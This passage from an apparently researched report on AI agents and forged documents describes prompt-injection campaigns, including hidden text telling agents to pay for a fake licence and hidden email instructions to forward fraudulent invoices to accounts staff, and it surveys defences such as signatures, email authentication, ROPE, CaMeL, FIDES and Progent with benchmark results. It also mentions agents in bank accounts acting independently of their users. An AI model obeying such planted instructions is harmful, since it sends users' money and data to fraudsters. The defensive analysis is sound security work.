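Li and colleagues found that a direct link was harmless, but that result doesn't seem to generalise. In Scammer4U, agents without privacy guidance usually gave away critical information on fraudulent websites that they had reached directly. The two studies used different models and sites, so the comparison is loose. Still, a developer should not assume that an agent will be suspicious of every site it reaches without a recommendation.

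None of these later results shows whether the current version of Comet would still open the Wells Fargo link. The evidence of a repair is clearest in the bunq case, because the people who found the problem also tested the fix.

### Criminals' attempts

Criminals have begun to publish web pages that target AI agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two examples. Zscaler sells cloud security, including protection against such pages.

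One attack used a website with false documentation for a software package, designed to rank highly when programmers or programming agents searched for the package. In hidden text, the attacker told agents that they needed to pay $3, by card or in cryptocurrency, for a licence to fix an error. Human visitors saw the same payment options. Zscaler found ten GitHub repositories, all from the same attacker, that linked to similar websites.

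Zscaler tested the site in a sandbox, using an agent it had built with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit. It ran the agent with 26 different models, and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models paid. Zscaler reports only one outcome per model, so the other 22 might also pay occasionally.

The second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text that described the copy as the official site. Zscaler asked the same number of models which sites were trustworthy.

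| What the model received | Models that accepted the false site |
|---|---|
| The false site and the official one | None of 26 |
| The false site and other web pages, but not the official one | 1 of 26 (GPT-5.4) |
| The false site alone | 1 of 26 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Zscaler concludes that a known genuine reference helps models reject a false site. A difference of one model in 26 is too small to establish that, but the conclusion is consistent with the impossibility argument that only outside evidence can distinguish a genuine document from a forgery. The results are fairly reassuring, since nearly every model rejected the false site in every condition.

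Zscaler says its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the agent and the payments were Zscaler's own. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but this is not evidence that any agent paid, because the amounts were larger than this scam requested and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier attacks.

Other criminals have added instructions for agents to ordinary invoice fraud. *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a product page from the email protection vendor Sublime Security, lists a report on such a campaign from 26 October 2026. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises what Sublime observed. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company. They appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company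 and included invented earlier correspondence. Most recipients were financial controllers.

The email contained a hidden instruction for any agent that read it to forward it, with the invoice, to an accounts-payable address at the recipient's company. Forwarding an email is routine, and an agent might have permission to do it without asking. But if an agent complied, the accounts staff would receive the invoice from a colleague's mailbox instead of a stranger's. The forgery would then arrive through a genuine internal channel, like the phishing message in bunq's app.

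Sublime tested the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent does not report that any agent forwarded an invoice or any company paid one, so the campaign counts as an attempt.

Attempts of this kind seem to be fairly new. In June 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the prompt injections Sublime had seen were meant to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. Such an attack helps an email reach its target, which may still be a person. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by October another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

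Invoice fraud against people is already common. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that Microsoft found in August 2026. The senders impersonated executives, told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000, and backed up the request with a false email thread involving the software company ServiceNow. Even without hidden instructions, these emails might deceive an agent that handles invoices, because the visible text already supplies a false invoice and a false approval. Criminals may therefore reach agents with frauds designed for people, and a count of hidden instructions would miss those cases.

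### Confirmed losses

None of these reports documents a deceived agent paying a criminal. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells security products, so it has no obvious reason to understate the threat. Its figure covers prompt injection in general, so the number of victims of forged sources could be even smaller.

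The true number may be higher, because such losses are hard to recognise. A company that pays a false invoice may record it as ordinary invoice fraud without finding out whether a person or an agent was deceived. To prove that an agent was responsible, an investigator would need runtime records showing that the forged document entered the model's input and led to the payment. A user who told an agent in general terms to pay invoices might not know that these records exist.

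Statistics on AI and fraud do not fill this gap. RUSI quotes a 370% increase in UK fraud reports that identify AI as an enabler, but that figure includes cases in which criminals used AI to deceive people. RUSI's example of an agent that follows hidden text in an invoice and pays a fraudster is hypothetical.

### Agents in customers' accounts

In autumn 2026, banks began to describe the scale of the agent activity they were seeing, but gave no figures. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, citing the news site Axios, reports that major US banks have detected unauthorized activity by outside agents in customers' online accounts. "Unauthorized" here often means that the bank had not approved the agent. In many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the bank's terms of service.

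Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, writes that sources at several banks described agents acting independently of their users' instructions. An agent can do that for many reasons, including a simple misunderstanding, so these reports are not evidence of forged documents. But they do show that agents already have the kind of access that a forged bank notice would exploit.

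Shopping agents create a similar exposure. In September, a coalition of global banks warned that these agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The volume is still small at John Lewis, the only retailer for which RUSI gives a figure. The British department store said agents accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

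Banks also have a financial interest in who pays when an agent makes a mistake. RUSI reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, urged customers in October to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". In the UK, two sets of refund rules exist, and neither may cover a payment made by a deceived agent. Banks must refund unauthorized payments, but a customer can consent to payments in advance, so a bank could argue that a business authorized the payment when it told its agent to settle invoices. Since October 2024, the UK has also required reimbursement when a fraudster tricks a consumer, charity or very small business into sending money. Those rules refer to deceiving "a consumer" and don't specify what happens when the fraudster deceives the customer's software.

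RUSI's analysis depends on what the customer agreed to. Permission to pay existing suppliers using verified account details is much narrower than permission to decide whom to pay, and the rules don't make clear which a customer grants by setting up an agent.

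## How a document's source could be authenticated and its contents checked

A user can restrict an agent to payments with verified account details, but someone then has to verify them. The runtime could check the bank notice in two ways, each of which catches mistakes that the other misses. It could try to establish that the bank wrote the notice, and it could check the new account number against a record that a forger doesn't control, whoever wrote the notice.

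### The case for authenticating sources

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem no longer applies once a check can tell genuine notices from forgeries, even imperfectly. Suppose a check accepts a share *ε* of forged notices and fails to accept a share *δ* of genuine ones. If the agent changes a payment only when the check accepts the notice, its two error rates are *ε* and *δ*, and both can be small.

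In the earlier cost example, one notice in 1,000 was forged, acting on a forgery cost $2,000 and blocking a genuine notice cost $5. With invented error rates of 1% for *ε* and 20% for *δ*, the average cost is 0.001 × 0.01 × $2,000 + 0.999 × 0.2 × $5, or about $1.02 per notice, compared with $2 for accepting everything. Almost all of the $1.02 comes from genuine notices that fail the check, so the benefit depends on how many honest senders make their documents verifiable. If forgers become ten times as active, accepting everything costs $20 per notice, while the cost with the check rises only to about $1.19.

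Better writing doesn't help a forger either, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. This is an advantage over defences based on analysing the text, since adapted emails succeeded much more often than fixed ones.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, tested a runtime that enforces rules about sources. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, a model lists the tools that can change something and the inputs through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. The developers review the list.
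2. For each task, another model, the router, decides where each of these inputs may come from. It reads the user's request but no retrieved documents, so a forger can't influence it.
3. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything it reads. It trusts the user's request, authenticated sources that the user named, and protected fields in the user's own records.
4. Before a sensitive tool runs, the software checks that each restricted input appears, in full, in a permitted source. Otherwise it blocks the call.

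Ma and colleagues compared these rules with simpler ones on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Permitted origin of sensitive inputs | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction and no defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Anything in the agent's environment | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| The user's request only | 18.3% | 0.0% |
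| A fixed rule for each input | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE's rules, chosen for each task | 36.7% | 0.3% |

Accepting values only from the user's request was safe but prevented the agent from completing most tasks. With ROPE, the agent completed twice as many, with almost no loss of security. In one task, the user asked the agent to summarise a document that Lily had linked to in an email and send her the summary. Another defence, which planned from the request alone, guessed Lily's address and sent the summary to the wrong place. ROPE let the agent take the address from Lily's authenticated email.

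With Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, ROPE held attack success on AgentDyn to 0.2% to 0.3% across four models. With three cheaper routers, which relaxed the rules more often, 1.6% to 5.8% of attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded. Forbidding any relaxation of the rules stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks with the cheaper routers.

Most of the successful attacks avoided the guarded inputs. In 23 of 51 such cases across two benchmarks, the harmful content appeared in the agent's reply to its user, and in 21 it appeared in a message to a recipient the user had chosen.

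The benchmark supplies truthful information about origins, as SudoBench does with its source labels. Ma and colleagues therefore measured what an agent gains from authenticated sources, but did not test whether a runtime can authenticate real sources.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets a reader check that the holder of a secret key signed a particular file, and that nobody has changed the file since. For the bank notice, the process would be:

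1. The bank's software computes a hash of the notice, *h* = *H*(*m*). A hash is a number of fixed length that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes even one character of the notice.
2. The software combines the hash with the bank's private key, which only the bank holds, to produce the signature *σ*. The bank sends *σ* with the notice.
3. The agent's runtime computes the hash of the notice it received.
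4. The runtime uses the bank's public key to check that *σ* matches this hash. It takes the key from a place the notice does not control, such as a record the user made when opening the account.
5. If the check succeeds, the runtime gives the model a source label, outside the document, that names the bank.

In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key is a pair of numbers *n* and *e*, and the private key is a number *d*. The signature on a hash *h* is *σ* = *h<sup>d</sup>* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h<sup>d</sup>* by *n*. The bank chooses the keys so that *σ<sup>e</sup>* mod *n* equals *h*. With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a hash of 4 has the signature 4<sup>7</sup> mod 33 = 16, and the runtime confirms that 16<sup>3</sup> mod 33 = 4. If a forger changes the account number and the hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Anyone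 can work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. A real *n* usually has more than 600 digits, and the method's security depends on how hard it is to factor.

Step 4 is the weak point in practice. If the runtime accepted a key from the notice itself, a forger could supply their own key and a signature that matches it. Certificates help because a third party, the certificate authority, vouches that a key belongs to a named organisation, but the runtime must still decide which authorities to trust.

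A thief who steals the bank's private key can sign convincing forgeries until the bank revokes the key and the runtime receives the revocation. Replacing a key is also risky, because the bank must announce the new one, and a forger can imitate that announcement as easily as a notice of new account details. The runtime should therefore accept a new key only if it is signed with the old key or certified by a certificate authority, and the agent should not have permission to edit the stored key.

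The label in step 5 has to identify the signer, because a forger could sign a document with their own key and it would still be accurate to label it "signed" or "authenticated". The runtime must also check the signature before converting the document to plain text for the model, because the conversion changes the bytes that the bank signed.

### Email authentication

Mail systems already use signatures of this kind. Three standards work together, and all of them rely on DNS, the internet's directory of domain names:

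- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework). The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server signs the message, and the receiving server finds the public key in DNS.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance). The domain in the visible "From" address must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM.

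DMARC is needed because SPF and DKIM can both pass for a domain that the reader never sees. According to *Securing Enterprise Email Against Quantum Threats* (2026), the domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. The receiving server may reject them, put them in a separate folder or accept them.

For the account notices, the bank has to publish the records, and the user's mail provider has to check each notice against them. Many providers write the result into the message's header, and the runtime then has to pass it on. The runtime should use only the entry that the user's own provider added, because a sender can include a false one.

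If a forger uses the bank's exact address, a strict DMARC policy can stop the email before the agent sees it. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) warns that email programs can't assume this protection is in place. Genuine messages can also fail authentication. A forwarding server is usually not on the original domain's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can invalidate the DKIM signature.

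DKIM can authenticate the link in the notice but not the document it links to. The runtime can also check that the link leads to the bank's own domain over HTTPS, which requires the server to prove that it holds a key for that domain. The page may still have changed since the bank sent the email. A signature on the document would cover the exact text that the agent reads.

A more common problem is that a forger can deceive readers without using the bank's address. According to *PiMRef* (2025), only 10% of the emails in PhishPot, an open collection of phishing messages, forged the sender's address. A forger can register a domain that resembles the bank's, publish valid records for it and pass all three checks. The checks correctly show that the email came from that domain, but the domain isn't the bank's. The PhishPot emails targeted people, so the proportion may differ for attacks on agents.

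*PiMRef* identifies the organisation an email claims to come from and compares the sender's domain with that organisation's known domains. A personal agent could use a simpler check, because its user has only a few banks. The runtime could store the banks' domains and attach a bank's name only to mail from that bank's domain. This would have exposed the false Wells Fargo email in Guardio's test, which came from a ProtonMail address.

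Email authentication can't stop a criminal who has taken over a real mailbox at the bank, because it verifies the domain an email came from, not who wrote it. The bank could sign payment notices with a separate key that staff mailboxes can't use, so that a criminal would also have to break into a second system to forge one.

### Signed PDFs and electronic seals

Email authentication covers a message in transit, whereas a signature inside a PDF stays with the file after the user saves or forwards it. The signature applies to a stated range of the file's bytes, and software can add material after someone has signed the file, so the runtime must confirm that the signature covers the version the agent is about to read.

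Under European Union law, organisations can attach electronic seals to documents, much as people sign them. A "qualified" seal meets stricter requirements and creates a legal presumption that the data is intact and came from the named organisation. EU countries publish lists of approved providers, which a runtime can use as an independent starting point for checking the seal's certificate. For the account notice, the bank would have to seal the document, and the runtime would have to check that the legal entity named in the certificate is exactly the user's bank, since a forger might own a company with a similar name.

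Many genuine documents have no signature or seal, and a strict runtime will reject them. Ma and colleagues describe an attack-free task in which the user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from the supplier's website and pay it. The bill was genuine, but ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in that unauthenticated document. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE blocked a call without any attack, 83 failed because the correct value appeared only in material that an attacker could have written.

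A seal might have saved that payment. Ma and colleagues suggest that verified signatures could make more sources eligible under their rules, but did not test this. Nobody appears to have published a test of agents that receive sealed PDFs.

When few senders use seals, a missing seal is weak evidence of forgery. It is stronger evidence if the bank has sealed every earlier notice. The prototype in *Securing Enterprise Email Against Quantum Threats* applies a similar rule to mail servers. It adds a second layer of cryptography in case quantum computers break the first. If a server that once published a record for the new layer stops doing so, the sender treats this as an attempt to weaken security and withholds the message. A runtime could similarly stop when an unsealed notice arrives in the name of a bank that normally seals its notices.

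### Content credentials and verifiable credentials

Content credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed history to a file. The history can record who made the file, what software they used, and how it was later edited. The credentials are used mainly for images, video and audio. Publishers and software makers have to add them, and every service that handles the file has to preserve them, but many services do not. A bank could attach credentials to its notice, which would let the runtime check who signed the history, but not whether the new account number is right.

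Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, proposing a new page format for agents and signed provenance chains for web content. They are mainly concerned with AI-generated text that other AI systems reuse, so the chains would record how closely people had supervised the content. The bank would have to publish its website in the new format. The paper describes a design for a future web and offers no evidence about forged notices.

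Verifiable credentials help establish who owns a public key. An issuer signs a claim about someone, a holder keeps the claim, and a verifier checks it (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026). A financial regulator could issue a credential stating that a particular public key belongs to a licensed bank. The runtime would check the regulator's signature and then use the bank's key to check the notice. It would need only the regulator's key in advance, rather than each bank's key.

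The credential often refers to its subject by a decentralized identifier, which the subject creates from its own public key without a central registry. The identifier alone shows only that someone controls the key. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at almost no cost, so the regulator would have to vouch for the bank. They propose using credentials to identify agents, but do not test whether credentials help an agent recognise a forged document.

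### Fetching the notice from a known address

An agent can also ignore the supplied link and look for the notice in the user's account on the bank's own website. This requires no new technology from the bank, and a forger who controls only the email can't influence what the agent finds there. The agent must take the website's address from a stored record, because a web search might return a copy of the site, as happened to shoppers looking for Russell & Bromley.

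The agent needs access to the account, and many users provide it by sharing their password. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, advises against this because the bank then can't distinguish the agent from the customer. The bank can instead use OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access, to give the agent a short-lived token with narrow permissions. If the token let the agent read notices but not edit payments, the agent could complete this check without putting money at risk.

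Finding the notice in the account would be strong evidence that the bank issued it. Its absence would be weaker evidence that it is forged, since a bank may send some notices only by post or email. If the agent can't find the notice, it could leave the payment unchanged and tell the user why.

Text on an authentic site may still come from a stranger, as with the payment references in bunq's app and the Reddit posts that Li and colleagues used. Ma and colleagues handle this by dividing records into fields. In a user's order history, ROPE trusts the order number, which the shop's system generated, but not the product description, which the seller wrote. If a tool's output format does not separate the two, ROPE trusts neither. An interface that returns separate fields is therefore easier to authenticate than a web page, which arrives as a single block.

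There is little direct evidence about how well agents perform this check. Bronder's model used its lookup tool reliably, but under much easier conditions. No published test seems to have had agents compare a bank notice with the notices in the user's account.

### True authors with no right to make the claim

A valid signature does not by itself justify acting on a document. Ma and colleagues give the example of a cryptographically signed advertisement. Its origin is certain, but the user never asked the agent to act on it. ROPE therefore requires both that the source is authenticated and that the user has named it.

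Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, measured how little a signature helps when a genuine author lies. Their agent had to choose between two software packages from a public registry. The publisher of one had falsely claimed in its package's description that the other package was no longer being developed. The publisher used its real account and gave the agent no instructions. The agent chose the publisher's package in all 72 trials. When the package had a valid signature, the agent still chose it in 69 trials, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

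Labeling each description as its own publisher's statement did not solve the problem either. In Louck and colleagues' test, the agent repeated the attribution and still chose the wrong package in all 72 trials. SudoBench's labels were much more effective, but they showed whether the author could be trusted, and the model also had instructions for what to do if the author could not.

Louck and colleagues propose checking a speaker's "standing", meaning whether the speaker is entitled to make claims about a particular subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not a competitor's. Software can check this by comparing the author of a statement with the registered owner of the package it describes, without deciding whether the statement is true. When the system intervened only on entries that failed this check, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded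 and changed none of 348 honest choices. Vulnerability to the attack varies greatly between models. Across thirteen other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, and removing the offending sentence reduced this to 10.3%.

The user's bank has standing to announce its own fees. But the new details in the notice are for an account that belongs to the company receiving the payment, so the bank is only passing on what it was told. A strict standing rule would require the company to confirm them. Even that would fail if a criminal controlled the company's mailbox, because a company has standing to give its own account number, and Louck and colleagues' check accepts claims that authors make about themselves.

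### Checking the account details

Document validation checks the contents of the notice, regardless of who wrote it. The simplest method is to compare the account number with an independent record, such as the existing payment or an old contract. This works well against a forged invoice that replaces a supplier's usual account number without mentioning the change. It works less well for the bank notice, which announces a change. A new number will not match old records whether it is genuine or forged, so the comparison can show that the number has changed but not that the change is legitimate. The agent or its user needs to confirm the change with the company, using contact details that did not come from the notice.

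The records an agent checks against need protection too. If an agent copies a forger's number into the user's list of payees, later checks against the list will approve it. Ma and colleagues prove that records stay trustworthy as long as whatever a tool writes into a trusted field either comes from the platform or passes a rule at least as strict as any rule that later relies on the field. The proof also assumes that the records were sound to begin with and that the platform correctly reports where data came from.

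Banks in the UK and the euro area can check whether a payee's name matches the account. The UK service is called Confirmation of Payee, and euro-area banks have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which reports a match, a near match or no match. Because the banks make the comparison, the check can protect a user whose agent has no special defences.

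The result of an account-name check depends on where the name comes from. Suppose the agent submits the new account number with the company's name from the existing payment record. If the number belongs to a forger's personal account, the names won't match. But if the agent copies both the name and the number from the notice, the forger can put the real account holder's name in the notice, and the check will succeed. The runtime should therefore take the name from the stored record.

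A forger may also open an account under a nearly identical company name. A genuine company may trigger a mismatch because it collects payments through a processor with a different name. A mismatch often produces only a warning, which the payer can override. Agents in Scammer4U often ignored their own suspicions, so letting the model decide whether to override the warning would be risky. The runtime could send the warning to the user instead. Nobody appears to have measured how agents respond to these warnings.

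Consistency checks look for errors within the document. An international bank account number (IBAN), for example, contains two check digits. Software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 to 35, divides the result by 97, and confirms that the remainder is 1. Any single mistyped digit changes the remainder, so this check would catch the bank employee's typing error from the earlier example, which a digital signature would preserve. A forger's account number would pass the check because it is a valid IBAN.

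Other checks might compare the notice's date, the customer reference or the country of the new account with the user's records. A forger working from a genuine letter can copy most of these details, so passing the checks is weak evidence that a notice is real. Fixed software rules seem better suited to these checks than a second model, because Pradhan and Goley's reviewing models also criticised valid claims.

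### Standards for agents and standards for documents

Much of the current work on identity standards helps a service establish which agent it is dealing with, but doesn't help the agent establish who wrote a document. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, treats agent authentication and content provenance as separate capabilities.

| Standard or protocol | What it helps to establish | Who relies on it |
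|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | What access a user has delegated to the agent | The bank or other service |
| SPIFFE | Which program is running | Other systems in the organisation |
| Web Bot Auth | Which registered agent sent a web request | The website |
| Agent Payments Protocol | What purchase the user authorized | The seller and the payment companies |
| DKIM and DMARC | Which domain an email came from | The recipient |
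| C2PA | Who signed a file's history | Anyone who opens the file |

Only the last two rows concern the author of something the agent reads.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a possible demonstration project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US agency NIST. Four of the project's five areas of interest are identifying the agent, authorizing it, linking it to a user and logging its actions. The fifth is tracking where prompts and input data come from, so that a system can consider their source when deciding what the agent may do. That could include source labels for documents, though the paper doesn't specify a method. The project would focus on agents within organisations and would not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources.

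The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The post that discusses password sharing followed in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offers a summary of the responses and invites comments on a rolling basis. The "SI" in its title stands for "super intelligence", the US government's newer term for AI.

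The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the email standards described above, is also working on identity for agents and other software. Web Bot Auth builds on the IETF's method for signing web requests. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains that a website checks a request's signature against a registered public key, but an ordinary script could use the same key, so the signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved. NIST mentions WIMSE, another IETF effort, which aims to identify programs that work across several systems. If the bank adopted both, it would know more about the agent visiting its website, but this wouldn't help the agent determine who wrote the notice.

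The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in 2025 with a group of payment firms, has a similar gap. It creates a signed record of what the user agreed to buy. Louck and colleagues report that earlier work identified three kinds of attack on the protocol. Two tamper with the signed record, and tying each purchase to the user's authorization prevents them. In the third, a false fact changes the agent's choice but leaves the record consistent, so the protocol can only limit how much the agent spends. For example, if a forged notice deceived an agent into choosing the wrong payee, the signatures could all be valid and the money would still go to the forger. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), whose title describes this weakness, proposes an additional defence for the protocol.

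## Defences that do not depend on knowing the source

Many genuine documents carry no signature, and a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. Some developers therefore assume that an agent will sometimes be wrong about who wrote a document, and limit what it can do as a result. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits how much any customer can receive, whether or not anyone detects the lie.

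Such limits also restrict honest use. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by eleven authors from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations, describes designs that protect agents by preventing them "from solving arbitrary tasks" (summarised under the same title in Willison, 2025). This approach is hard to apply to the bank notice because the user wants the agent to act on genuine notices.

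### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading. It builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", to divide an agent's work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but no retrieved documents. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, using a restricted version of the Python language.
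2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from a document, such as a name or number, the interpreter gives the document to a second model that has no tools. The interpreter stores that model's answer as a variable in the program.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
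5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. Developers write these policies as Python functions.

Instead of refusing outright, the interpreter can ask the user to confirm, according to TechSpot. CaMeL's labels are called "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's tokens, they describe a value and don't by themselves grant access to anything.

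The planning model has to write its program for handling the account notices before anyone has opened them. If the program allows for a change of account details, it fetches the bank's emails, opens the links, has the second model extract any new account number, and updates the matching payment.

The forged notice gets through the first four steps. The second model correctly extracts the forger's number, and the interpreter labels the number as coming from a web page. The plan is what the user wanted and only the number is wrong, so separating the models does not prevent the fraud, and the policy in step 5 has to stop it.

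Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a suitable policy for payments: AG(*pay* ⇒ ¬(*r* ∨ *a*)). *Pay* means that the program sends money, *r* that the recipient came from an untrusted source, and *a* that the amount did. AG means that the rule must hold at every step of every possible run. The same rule for edits to regular payments would block the forger's number without any part of the system having to recognise the forgery. It would also block the number in a genuine notice. The rule is similar to the strictest policy in MITRE's 1977 report, but it applies to one value at a time, so the agent can still read and summarise the notice.

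CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so a task may fail after most of the work is done. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks some rules before the program starts. If it finds a path through the program that breaks a rule, it describes the path to the planning model, which can then revise the plan, for example by adding an approval step.

### Results on the banking tasks

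AgentDojo includes 16 banking tasks that give an agent access to a simulated bank account and some files. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on these tasks three times each, with its policies off and on. They then repeated the tasks with each of nine planted attacks.

| CaMeL's policies | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Attacks that succeeded, both models |
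|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| On | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

The attack counts exclude unfinished runs. Enabling the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

Few attacks succeeded even without policies, largely because of how the tasks and attacks were paired. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. For example, an attack to send money can't succeed when the user has only asked for a summary of recent transactions. The forged notice isn't limited in this way, because the user's own task may require changing a payment.

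*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across all of AgentDojo. With its adapted version of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Choi and colleagues also used CaMeL to test strict tracking against data injection. The strict setting, which stopped every attack, also tracks how a value affects which branch of the program runs.

CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with an undefended agent. Developers also have to document the format of each tool's output, because the planning model writes code to process that output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes this as a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

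The labels are only useful if the software tracks them correctly. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer string of text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted, so a forger's account number could lose its label. CaMeL also clears its labels when it retries a failed plan, although the new plan may depend on error messages from the failed one. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language, LLMbda, and proved that its rules for labels prevent such leaks. The developer still has to label the sources correctly.

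### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda that completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies. It does this partly through endorsement, in which the planning model decides, before the agent reads any outside material, that the program may use a particular untrusted value as if it were trusted. Because of this timing, a document can't persuade the model to endorse the document's own contents. When the researchers removed endorsement, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with Qwen3.7-Plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

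Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on this agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Both succeeded against GPT-5.2, in two of its three runs of that combination. Without endorsement, the agent would not make the payment.

The forged bank notice is one such attack, so the low overall rate gives little reassurance about it. Garby and colleagues consider these attacks out of scope for defences that track information flow, since stopping them selectively would require judging the file's content. A similar attack succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and its developers also considered it out of scope.

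### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES. FIDES also uses labels and policies, but it keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns a record, FIDES shows the planning model the trusted fields and replaces the untrusted ones with variable names. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them.

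A developer can restrict the form of the isolated model's answer. If the model may only answer yes or no, an attacker who controls the document can influence just one bit, which a policy may treat as safe enough. The model could indicate that a notice announces a change, and the agent could then alert the user, but a yes-or-no answer can't contain an account number. A developer might also let the model choose from the user's existing payees, because a forger could then divert money only to someone the user already pays.

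In AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks without policies and 37.5% with them. FIDES completed 52.5% with policies. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none had really succeeded. Many of FIDES's failures on ordinary tasks were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but once the agent has read an untrusted file, the policy blocks it from scheduling a payment.

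The labels can also protect the user's data. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a policy that lets an agent send data only if every recipient has permission to read it. A looser version also allows other recipients if no untrusted material influenced the decision to send. Both would stop a forged notice from getting the agent to send the user's personal details to a stranger, whatever source the notice named.

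### Progent's privilege rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) developed Progent, which sits between an agent and its tools. It holds a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which inputs. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is software that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. The new rules take effect automatically if they allow nothing that the old ones did not, but any expansion needs approval.

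The initial rules for the account notices might let the agent read only the bank's emails and the linked pages. After the agent reads the forgery, the model that writes the rules might propose allowing the agent to change the payment account to the forger's. The solver would classify this as an expansion, however convincing the notice was, and Progent could ask the user to approve it. But Progent doesn't track where values come from, so if the initial rules had allowed payment changes with any account number, Progent would accept the forger's without asking.

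On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% even when it approved every expansion automatically, so most of the protection came from the rules the model proposed rather than the approval step. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

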